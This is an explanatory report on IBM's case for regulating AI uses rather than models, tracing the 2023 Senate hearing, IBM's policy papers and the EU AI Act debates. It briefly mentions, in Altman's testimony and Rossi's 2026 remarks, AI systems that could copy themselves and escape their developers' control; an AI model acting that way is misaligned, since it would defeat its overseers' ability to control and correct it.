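# IBM's "precision regulation": the case for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology

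## The May 2023 Senate hearing: rules for uses or licences for models

IBM uses the term "precision regulation" for laws that regulate particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as hiring or credit decisions, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged the US Senate to take this approach in May 2023. The other two witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a new government agency to license AI models themselves.

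The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he began by playing what seemed to be his own opening remarks, then explained that ChatGPT had written them and the voice was an AI clone of his. He and several colleagues regretted that Congress had left social media alone for so long, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators for regulation.

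OpenAI sold its chatbot directly to the public, while IBM sells AI tools to businesses. Montgomery reminded the senators more than once that IBM was not a consumer company. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, testified as a critic of the current technology.

IBM wanted rules on uses, which set duties according to the job that someone gives an AI system. Licensing is one of the rules on models, which set duties according to what a model can do or the computing power behind it, whatever its use. Under licensing, a company must get a regulator's permission before it develops or releases a model, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A frontier model is a foundation model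 at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is one that uses it on real people or tasks, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with a supplier's software. A high-risk use is one that legislators or regulators list as likely to do serious harm and make subject to stricter duties.

### Three proposals

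Altman gave the fullest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. He proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards consisting of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he called for audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency would decide alone whether a model met the standards.

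Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on where to draw the line for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure is the computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to move as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the line by capabilities, which is harder but more accurate. His two off-the-cuff examples were the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the line would work under a different framework.

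Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act. Altman wanted both, so he was proposing licences in addition to rules on uses, and he disagreed with IBM about whether to regulate models as well. Five weeks later, in *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) noted that many existing laws already applied to AI and that policymakers in medicine, education and employment were adapting the laws in their fields. He proposed licensing only future generations of the most capable foundation models, and compared this with licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He acknowledged that it was still unclear how to define these models and how to spare smaller firms an undue burden.

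Marcus based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Before releasing a system widely, a company would have to submit a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. After release, a "nimble monitoring agency" would keep watch and could recall products. He told Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for this, because there were many risks and the field required more expertise and coordination than separate agencies could provide.

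Marcus worried most that a company could put a system in front of 100 million people with no external review. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed simple registration for small research deployments and much closer scrutiny for large ones. He also wanted licences for all deployed generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. His scheme would require a full review of a mediocre chatbot with a huge audience, while Altman's might require nothing. Altman's agency could, however, require a licence for a very capable model that never left the laboratory and so escaped Marcus's review.

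Altman and Marcus also both hoped for an international body. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought American power over the supply of AI chips would give Washington leverage to set standards. Marcus later said that Altman had told him just before the session that he supported the idea, and that he was amazed when Altman repeated this to the senators.

Montgomery asked Congress to regulate "the deployment of AI in specific use cases" rather than the technology itself, with the strongest rules for the uses that put people at greatest risk. She wanted those uses to be clearly defined and subject to impact assessments, and she wanted people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

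### Montgomery under questioning

Durbin asked her why a major company was inviting regulation. She answered that trust was IBM's licence to operate, and that government should regulate AI "at the point of risk", where the technology meets society.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, from an agency nimbler and smarter than Congress. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus backed the agency without hesitation. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and preferred to build on what was already in place. Asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she said, "Some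 of them, potentially, yes." She began to explain that the first task was to define the risks clearly, but before she could say which tools she meant, Graham moved on to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. She may have meant tools for high-risk uses, which would largely fit precision regulation, rather than models above some capability threshold.

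Chris Coons of Delaware, who spoke next, asked whether the European Union was going the right way with its AI Act, then still a draft. Montgomery called the conception of the Act "very consistent with this concept of precision regulation". She then returned, unprompted, to Graham's question. She said she did not want the search for a new agency to slow action on present risks, and that existing regulators had already made clear that they could act in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators lack resources and many of the legal powers they need. Montgomery agreed, which was a sizeable concession because her case for relying on existing regulators now depended on Congress first giving them those resources and powers.

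IBM's witness moved furthest from the company's position under questioning from Cory Booker of New Jersey, the son of two IBM employees. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency for AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out what the right agency would be. She eventually said yes, after describing a Congress with the skills and resources to impose requirements on "the uses of the technology" and to understand emerging risks. Stronger existing regulators could also fit that description.

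Montgomery left room at the hearing for licences on some tools and for a specialised agency, so it is too simple to say that IBM opposed licensing. It is less certain how much weight to give these answers, because she gave them in fragments and under pressure, and her written statements before and after the hearing are firmer. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she called it "a serious error" to regulate AI in a vacuum rather than in its applications. On 5 June, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she gave Durbin a list of seven policies that IBM supported. The list includes neither a licence nor a new agency; the nearest item is a mechanism for finding harms that existing regulators cannot remedy.

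### Doubts on the senators' side

Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was unsure about both approaches. She could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and when Altman suggested labels on AI-generated images, she pointed out that labels do not require licensing. Altman agreed, and said licensing was meant for the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do in 2023. On the products then on the market, this put him closer to Montgomery than their answers to Graham suggest. It is also in tension with the persuasion threshold he offered Ossoff later that morning, because he had already told Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, that the power of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns.

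Hirono then turned to Montgomery. She said a person can ask the same AI tool for a funny joke or for something to use in an election fraud, and she did not know how use-based regulation would distinguish between them. She thought Congress would probably need to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at uses. Hirono's time ran out before Montgomery could reply. Montgomery came closest to answering a little later, when Alex Padilla of California asked about AI's other applications. She granted that generative systems create new problems of misleading and deceptive content that need study, but she still thought regulation should apply where AI touches people and society.

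Peter Welch of Vermont had concluded that an agency was necessary, and he asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said it could slow American companies while China advanced, and could impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a start-up could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it regulates. He feared measures that looked like action but did little except keep small competitors out. Montgomery was more concerned about the harms that companies were already causing, and she wanted to hold them responsible "agency or no agency".

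Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, spoke as an enforcer. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without resources, above all scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. He did not reject a new agency, and at the end of the hearing he acknowledged that Congress's slowness might be a reason to have one. His warning is also relevant to IBM's plan, given what Coons had said about existing regulators.

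Hawley expected the industry to end up controlling any agency, as he thought had usually happened over the past hundred years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress create a federal private right of action, a statutory right for individuals to bring their own claims, and allow class actions too. Altman seemed puzzled, since he thought people could already sue OpenAI, but he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he thought it too slow to be the main remedy because a case can take a decade or more. He also pointed to gaps in the law, since nobody had worked out how to treat billions of pieces of misinformation as opposed to a single false statement.

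Montgomery's reply to Hawley is the hardest to reconcile with IBM's written position. Blumenthal suggested to her that the duty of care she had mentioned fitted the idea of a private right of action. "Yes, that's exactly right," she said, adding that a company that discriminates in hiring or credit is responsible whether it relied on a tool or a person. But in her written answers of 5 June, Montgomery asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action", and saw no need for a new liability framework because the common law was mostly adequate. Her earlier remarks on reasonable care had concerned Section 230, so she may have agreed to more than she intended. Altman and Marcus both favoured a new liability framework in their written answers.

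### What Altman and Marcus have said since

At a 2024 event in Seattle, Marcus again called for an FDA-like approval process for new forms of AI that carry considerable risks, GeekWire reported. In May 2026, he criticised the state of American AI legislation in a Fortune commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques. According to its headline, there were 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

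Altman's position had changed considerably by the time he next testified to Congress, on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the race with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and Altman as worried that ill-considered rules could slow American AI down. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Altman did not think the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to set AI standards, though he said it could help. He favoured "sensible" regulation "that does not slow us down".

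Altman's 2025 remarks are hard to read as anything but a retreat from his 2023 testimony. A person could consistently oppose a duty on every developer and support a licence for a few frontier models, because the licence is narrower. But one of the three things Altman asked Kennedy for in 2023 was testing before release, and he told Graham that an agency should clearly be able to put a company out of business.

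In September 2026 Altman sounded warmer towards government scrutiny in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, and said he expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to matter more as models grew more capable. The review was voluntary, he noted, whereas the agency he described in 2023 could have refused OpenAI a licence.

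## What IBM's precision regulation asks for and where it came from

IBM made its case for precision regulation of AI more than three years before the Senate hearing. It published a short paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 January 2020, the day before Ginni Rometty, then its chief executive, led a panel on AI on the sidelines of the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels wrote the paper. They ran the IBM Policy Lab, the company's new forum for policy work. The paper argued that it was "past time to move from principles to policy" and that no single set of rules could suit every industry using AI.

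### The 2020 paper

Hagemann and Leclerc's framework has three pillars. The first is accountability proportionate to the risk of an application and to a company's role in it. The second is transparency about where companies use AI, how they use it and why it reaches its conclusions. The third is fairness and security, which companies would check by testing for bias before deployment and, where appropriate, during use.

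From these pillars they drew five duties for companies, all of which would grow with the risk:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official to answer for risk assessments and efforts to reduce harm.
2. Assess each system's potential for harm. A cursory look may do for a low-risk system, but a company must document a high-risk assessment in detail, keep it for a minimum period and let auditors see it.
3. Disclose the system's purpose to consumers and businesses. Companies could keep their source code and trade secrets private, and a benign application might need no disclosure.
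4. Explain how the system reached any conclusion that could significantly affect someone, which means keeping records of its input and training data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security before and after deployment, and fix the problems.

A company would judge risk by how much harm the intended use could do, how automated the system is, and how heavily the end user relies on it. None of these criteria covers how capable the underlying model is, which is unsurprising because the paper predates ChatGPT by almost three years.

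The paper divides responsibility between "providers", which contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", which train, manage or operate the models in commercial use. A company can be both. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted each duty to fall on whoever can better control the harm. Their terms only roughly match "developer" and "deployer", because they treat training as the owner's work. That suited a bank that trained a model on its own loan records with a supplier's tools. It fits less well when a bank rents a foundation model, because the developer has already done most of the training and holds much of the information the bank would need to explain a decision.

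IBM had endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the paper borrows their emphasis on transparency and trustworthiness. Hagemann and Leclerc also credited the OECD with the idea that accountability differs between stages of development, which is a generous reading of the sentence they quoted. In it, the OECD asks governments to support an "agile transition" from research to deployment, and does not mention who should answer for harm.

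They thought governments could encourage good testing without new AI-specific requirements. Standards bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would bring experts together to write common standards, which companies would adopt voluntarily. As one possible incentive, governments could offer "liability safe harbor protections", or some legal protection for firms that certify that they follow the standards. Hagemann had previously worked on "soft law", the use of tools such as standards and guidance in place of binding rules, which may explain the preference for voluntary standards.

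The paper also cites polling in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "a precision regulation approach" for technology, while fewer than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. The phrase was IBM's own, and the paper does not give the question's wording, so these figures are weak evidence of what respondents thought they were choosing.

### The 2023 version

In her written testimony, Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, but the rules for desks and aeroplanes are not mainly about the wrench. She listed the same four elements she described to the senators: stricter rules for riskier uses, a clear definition of those uses, disclosure, and impact assessments. In the written version, she also specified that the assessments should include tests for bias and that deployers should keep monitoring and retesting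 certain high-risk systems.

The main change from 2020 was who decides what counts as risky. Hagemann and Leclerc had left companies to assess their own systems, while Montgomery wanted a common definition so that companies would know in advance which requirements applied. She dropped the safe harbours, kept the ethics official and added an internal ethics board. She said IBM's own ethics board had been central to the company's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition.

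The following week, in an opinion article in The Hill titled *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she again said that AI's risk arises where it affects people. She added that rules on uses put oversight close to the people they are meant to protect.

One request in the testimony does not fit the wrench analogy. Montgomery wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about a model's development and performance, and the data they used to train it. This is a rule on models, because it applies to the developer whatever the customer builds. The rule is light, since developers would not need permission to release a model, and IBM was already giving clients "AI Factsheets", which Montgomery likened to nutrition labels. But in the list of policies she sent to Durbin three weeks later, she mentioned disclosure only for "consumer-facing uses of AI". She may have been abbreviating,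 or IBM may not have thought of the developer's duty as a separate demand.

IBM addressed foundation models in *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper that Montgomery cited in her testimony. She wrote it with Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, and Joshua New of the Policy Lab. In their summary, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, they accepted that these models can amplify old risks and pose new ones, such as plausible but false output. They still wanted policy to be "technology neutral" and to focus on deployers. They asked policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between kinds of business model, and study emerging risks carefully.

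### One model, two uses

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that supports credit decisions. Suppose a travel company uses a model for the first job and a bank uses the same model for the second. The table combines the duties in IBM's 2020 paper with those Montgomery proposed in 2023.

| | Restaurant chatbot | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Discloses technical information and training data | Makes the same disclosure and shares responsibility for bias testing |
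| **Deployer: assessment** | Makes a brief appraisal of possible harm | Completes a detailed impact assessment that auditors can inspect |
| **Deployer: disclosure** | Tells customers they are dealing with AI | Tells applicants that AI influenced the decision, and gives basic facts about the model and its bias tests |
| **Deployer: testing** | Does little, in line with the low risk | Tests for bias before launch, then monitors and retests |
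| **Deployer: explanation** | Owes none for a routine suggestion | Explains how the system reached its conclusion |

If the bank discriminates against an applicant, it cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because existing anti-discrimination law still applies. If the travel company starts offering loans through its chatbot, it takes on the bank's duties even though the model has not changed. Under licensing, by contrast, a model used by both companies could need a licence regardless of which of them was lending money.

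The position of a general model's developer is less clear, because IBM's 2020 paper calls for every provider to assess potential harm from the intended use, and a general model has no single intended use. A common list of high-risk uses would help only if the developer knew what its customers were doing with the model.

### Who would enforce the rules

Montgomery had told Booker that she could imagine a specialised AI agency, but in The Hill she argued against one. She wrote that a new agency would lack, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railways. It would also take years to set up, add red tape and face the same shortages of money and staff as existing regulators. She wanted Congress to focus on "making every agency an AI agency". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would oversee self-driving systems, because it already regulates cars.

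Existing agencies would get money to build their AI expertise, and Congress would encourage them to learn from businesses and academics. They could also get advice from an AI Center of Competence, which would not regulate. It would be in either the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, or the White House science office. Finally, a national privacy or AI law would give people rights over their data and protect them from consequential decisions made by AI when its use is not disclosed.

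The point about expertise is persuasive where a regulator already understands the activity, as with cars or railways. The point about resources is weaker, because it also applies to existing agencies, and her plan would require many of them to learn about AI at once. The advisory centre would partly address this problem.

In her written answers, Montgomery also asked for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on similar concerns. Because she opposed a private right of action as well, people could still bring claims under the common law but could not sue for a breach of the new statute. Together, these positions would leave enforcement of the new rules almost entirely to federal agencies. The shortage of resources that Coons raised at the hearing would then matter even more, because neither states nor individuals could easily make up for a weak federal regulator.

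### Krishna's three tenets

Arvind Krishna, Rometty's successor as chief executive, condensed IBM's position into three tenets later in 2023. Inquirer Business published one version in the Philippines on 10 October, as *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). Krishna addressed an otherwise similar version to Congress and the administration.

The first tenet is to regulate "AI risk, not AI algorithms". Krishna cited the semiconductor industry as a precedent, where governments have never licensed the invention of new chips but do regulate when, where and how people use them. The comparison is less exact than he suggested, because American export controls have restricted advanced chips according to their computing performance since 2022.

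The second tenet is to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable. An employer that uses AI in hiring should not be immune from discrimination charges, and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. In the American version, Krishna called Section 230 a "cautionary tale" and opposed another broad liability shield that would apply whether or not a company had taken reasonable care. His position is compatible with the safe harbours IBM proposed in 2020, which would have protected only companies that certified to a standard, but IBM's emphasis had moved from limiting liability to accepting it.

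The third tenet is to support open innovation and reject a licensing regime, which Krishna said would burden smaller and open-source developers and risk regulatory capture. He made no exception for "some" tools, though Montgomery had been open to licensing those when Graham questioned her.

The first and third tenets fit together easily, because a government that regulates uses has less reason to license models. The second is harder to reconcile with the rest of IBM's programme. Krishna wanted creators to be held accountable for harm, but the foundation-model paper asked policymakers to focus on deployers, and Montgomery opposed both a new liability framework and a new right to sue. These positions are compatible, since an agency or a common-law court could still hold a developer responsible. But IBM's promise of accountability for creators is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a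 victim would have to rely on existing law to trace a harm from a deployer's system back to the developer's model.

### IBM's interest in the policy

Precision regulation suits IBM's business. In her answers to Durbin on children's safety, Montgomery said that rules should target the companies deploying systems that interact with individuals. IBM has few consumer products, so those rules would usually apply to other companies.

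Rules on uses also create a need for record-keeping and oversight, and IBM sells products for both. In *IBM CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Krishna (2026) described an "AI operating layer" that controls what a company's AI agents may see and do, and "keeps the record a regulator will one day ask for". IBM's watsonx and Red Hat products belong to that layer. Millward (2026) reported in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’* that IBM's AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

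IBM also has a stake in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Krishna described a chip-design task in which an open-weight model produced a 52-fold speedup for $26, while a leading proprietary model produced a 204-fold speedup for $299. He advised businesses to use the cheap model for early exploration and the expensive one for the final design. A licensing regime that held back open-weight models would threaten the use of the cheap model. IBM has less to lose from rules that burden only the largest models. *放弃大模型 克里希纳能否带领IBM完成大象转身？* (2026), an October article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described the company as giving up large models and betting on specialised ones and software subscriptions.

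IBM's disagreement with Altman over licensing complicates the charge of self-interest. A licence limited to frontier models would burden OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before it burdened IBM, and rules on uses would fall on banks, hospitals and employers, the kind of customers IBM wants. If IBM had wanted only to hold back its rivals, it would have had a reason to side with Altman.

Montgomery anticipated the charge of self-interest in The Hill, where she wrote that her reasons were "grounded in historical precedent, not ideology or corporate self-interest". Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, had been more candid in *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020). He said that compliance with standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower companies' legal liability. He also said that if the industry refused or waited, governments would react to some event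 with more prescriptive rules. Brody and Carville described IBM's goal as rules stricter than industry would write alone but looser than governments might impose. They added that leading the debate could restore some of IBM's lost prominence in cutting-edge technology.

IBM's interest is a reason to be wary of parts of the package, above all federal preemption and the opposition to private lawsuits, though it does not make IBM's argument wrong. Those two positions protect companies, and neither follows from the idea of regulating uses. Congress could write rules for credit and hiring and still let states add to them and individuals sue to enforce them.

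### IBM's position in 2026

By May 2026 the US government was examining models from companies including Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Krishna discussed this oversight in an interview for FOX Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, which PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026) dates to 5 May. He repeated the case for regulating uses, saying that banking regulators had always intended to regulate what banks do with AI and had not treated it as a different technology. He used "Goldilocks" to mean a middle path between too many rules and too few.

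But he also accepted the security reviews, provided that officials reached their judgement "within a few days or a few weeks" and did not build a "bloated bureaucracy". These reviews examine the model itself, so accepting them softens Montgomery's 2023 warning against regulating AI apart from its applications. It still falls well short of support for licensing, because Krishna did not say that the reviews should be compulsory or that the government should be able to block a release.

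The following month Krishna thanked President Trump at the White House for two executive orders. Prokerala's *IBM's Arvind Krishna hails US quantum drive* reported that the orders concerned quantum computing and quantum-resistant encryption, so his thanks don't show that he supports any order on AI.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Rossi, by then IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, discussed the resulting debate with Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*. She rejected the idea that safety and competitiveness conflict. Asked which present risks people underestimate, she began with discrimination in employment, credit and health care, the sort of harm that precision regulation handles best. She also named the loss of trust in information and the danger that people who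 rely too heavily on machines will lose some of their judgement.

Rossi also said that no country wants AI systems that escape control or that attackers use for large-scale cyberattacks. She saw room for the United States and China to cooperate on technical standards, testing methods and safety practices. These measures would apply to models as well as uses, but she presented them as matters for international cooperation and did not propose licences.

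Seven weeks later Rossi was blunter about a slowdown. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said at an event in Italy, as Pulcini (2026) reported for the news agency Adnkronos in *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile*. Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026) included more of her reasoning, which was that people who talk of slowing new capabilities are treating them as separate from the development of governance. In 2023 Montgomery had opposed a six-month pause, arguing that AI systems "are within our control today". Rossi argued instead that a slowdown could not work, an objection that does not depend on the systems being under control.

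Krishna, meanwhile, had begun to emphasize the drawbacks of regulation. On 16 November, in IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), he praised India's restraint and said that over-regulation in Europe had left "like, no ecosystem at all". His view contrasts sharply with Montgomery's approval of the draft AI Act at the 2023 hearing, though he did not name the Act or say which European rules he meant.

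## The same argument in the making of the EU AI Act

The first version of the European Union's AI Act regulated uses of AI, and the final version also regulated models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then amended it and settled the main points in December 2023. The idea of precision regulation was circulating in Europe before IBM published its paper, so the first version's close resemblance to it doesn't show that IBM inspired the law.

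### Where the Commission got its approach

In June 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for risk-based governance, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. That October a commission advising the German government proposed stricter conditions for algorithms with more potential to do harm. The conditions ranged from no special controls to a partial or total ban, according to *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from Germany's data protection authority, the BfDI.

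IBM published its paper on 21 January 2020. The same day, Brody and Carville reported that Bloomberg had obtained a draft of the Commission's white paper, which proposed rules for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. The Commission therefore cannot have taken its basic idea from IBM's paper.

IBM had an earlier opportunity through the expert group, which included Francesca Rossi of IBM. WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* notes that the group's report advised against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and also called for new regulation. The warning suited IBM, but Rossi was only one member of a group that ended with 50 experts, 23 of them from industry, according to Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. These accounts don't show that IBM's participation changed the result.

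The European Commission published the final version, *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 19 February. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a risky sector and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. Health care might be a risky sector, for example, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment system would not usually justify legislation. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission also mentioned the German scheme as one of several national initiatives that could fragment the EU's market if the EU did nothing.

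BSA, a trade association for business software companies including IBM, replied to the white paper in *AI for Europe*. It asked the Commission to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to which could better prevent a harm. IBM had proposed much the same division between "providers" and "owners" a few months earlier. Jean-Marc Leclerc, who co-wrote IBM's paper, also chaired BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the biography IBM printed with the paper. IBM's ideas could plausibly have reached Brussels through BSA, although BSA had other large members who would also have gained from this division.

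### The 2021 proposal and IBM's requests

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four groups. It banned a few practices and set detailed requirements for high-risk uses. Systems such as chatbots had only transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters had no new duties, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* explained. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traced the proposal to the white paper, to a promise by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to requests from Parliament and the heads of government. The heads of government had asked for a clear decision on which applications were high-risk.

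In its submission on the draft, IBM (2021) welcomed the approach of regulating high-risk uses, "not the AI technology itself". It supported the bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also asked for many changes. Comparing those requests with the final Act tests IBM's influence more directly than the general resemblance between IBM's position and the Act.

| IBM's request in 2021 | The final Act |
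|---|---|
| Make a customer responsible if it turns a general tool into a high-risk system | Includes a similar rule |
| Spare suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models the duties of a provider | Gives developers of general-purpose models duties of their own |
| Stop treating all human-resources software as high-risk | Keeps employment on the list, but exempts some systems that pose no significant risk |
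| Drop the demand that data be "free of errors" | Asks for this only "to the best extent possible" |
| Remove regulators' access to source code | Keeps the access, under conditions |
| Allow more than 24 months before the rules apply | Sets 24 months for most rules |

The table shows that IBM got some of what it wanted, though its clearest loss was on pre-trained models. Where IBM did better, other companies had wanted similar things. *Byte by byte*, an account by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group very critical of the technology industry, says that Uber complained about the classification of all employment systems as high-risk and that many other firms wanted flexibility. The table therefore can't show that IBM caused these outcomes.

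The employment request is awkward for IBM, since hiring is one of its standard examples of a use that needs rules. It still follows from IBM's logic, because software that schedules interviews is less dangerous than software that rejects applicants. But the more finely a law divides uses, the more it relies on someone to classify each system correctly. Under the Act, the company selling the system usually does this. Parliament's legal service objected that this left companies too much room to decide whether their systems were high-risk.

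### Why foundation models did not fit

The Commission's scheme classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A developer that built software to rank job applicants knew it was making a high-risk system. A foundation model has no single intended purpose, so its developer could not place it in any one risk category.

Legislators had two obvious ways to fix the scheme, and both had problems. If they treated every foundation model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, a model used mostly to write holiday itineraries would face the strictest rules. If they applied those rules only once a company used the model for a high-risk purpose, that company would be responsible for training data it had never seen. IBM's submission favoured the second approach, with suppliers helping their customers comply. As in its 2020 paper, IBM had in mind customers who trained systems on their own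 data, not companies renting a model like GPT-4.

In late 2022 the Council called for some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. In March 2023 the two members of Parliament leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that systems able to write complex texts without human oversight should count as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

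Parliament dropped that idea and in June adopted separate duties for foundation models. As Corporate Europe Observatory described them, developers would have to show the authorities how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that the content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These were rules on models, since they applied before anyone had chosen a use. A Stanford University study found that most developers did not yet meet them.

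That autumn Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for the most capable foundation models, and negotiators considered regular checks by independent auditors. Mangin reported in *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that France and Germany were among the governments that objected. They wanted the rules to depend on the risk of AI systems, not of the models underneath.

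### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They said the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Montgomery had told the Senate almost the same thing in May, shortly before she praised the draft Act.

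The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and developers would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. So even the most prominent opponents of rules on models wanted developers to disclose information about them. Like Montgomery, who asked for disclosure about training data, the governments accepted that deployers need information that only the developer has.

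The code proposed in their paper would have been quicker to revise than a statute when the technology changed. It would also have avoided Parliament's duties, which would have applied even to a model with no dangerous use. But enforcement would have been weak, because a developer could break the code at least once without penalty.

The governments also had domestic reasons for their position. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister then advising Mistral, said the Act's provisions would effectively ban European language models. Those interests are enough to explain the paper without any influence from IBM, and the resemblance between the governments' argument and IBM's is evidence only that they shared views.

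### The industry statements

Two industry statements in the autumn of 2023 made the same case. In September, CCIA Europe, the European arm of a technology trade association, led a group of 15 associations that wanted any rules for foundation models to cover only their high-risk applications. The associations said strict requirements for the "basic building blocks" of AI would soon be out of date.

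On 27 November, nine days after the three-country paper, six associations issued the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (BSA, 2023). They wrote that the Act was supposed to regulate uses according to risk, "not the types of technology being used". They disliked labels such as "highly capable", which they thought had no clear link to the risk of a finished system. But they wanted the Act to ensure that foundation-model developers gave deployers information about their models' capabilities and limitations. The signatories were BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, the German internet association eco, and the Information Technology Industry Council.

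IBM belonged to BSA at the time, and BSA's chief executive listed it among the members in her Senate testimony that September (Espinel (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*). As a member, IBM was probably comfortable with the statement, especially given Leclerc's role at BSA, but membership does not show that IBM wrote or requested it. Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP were also members.

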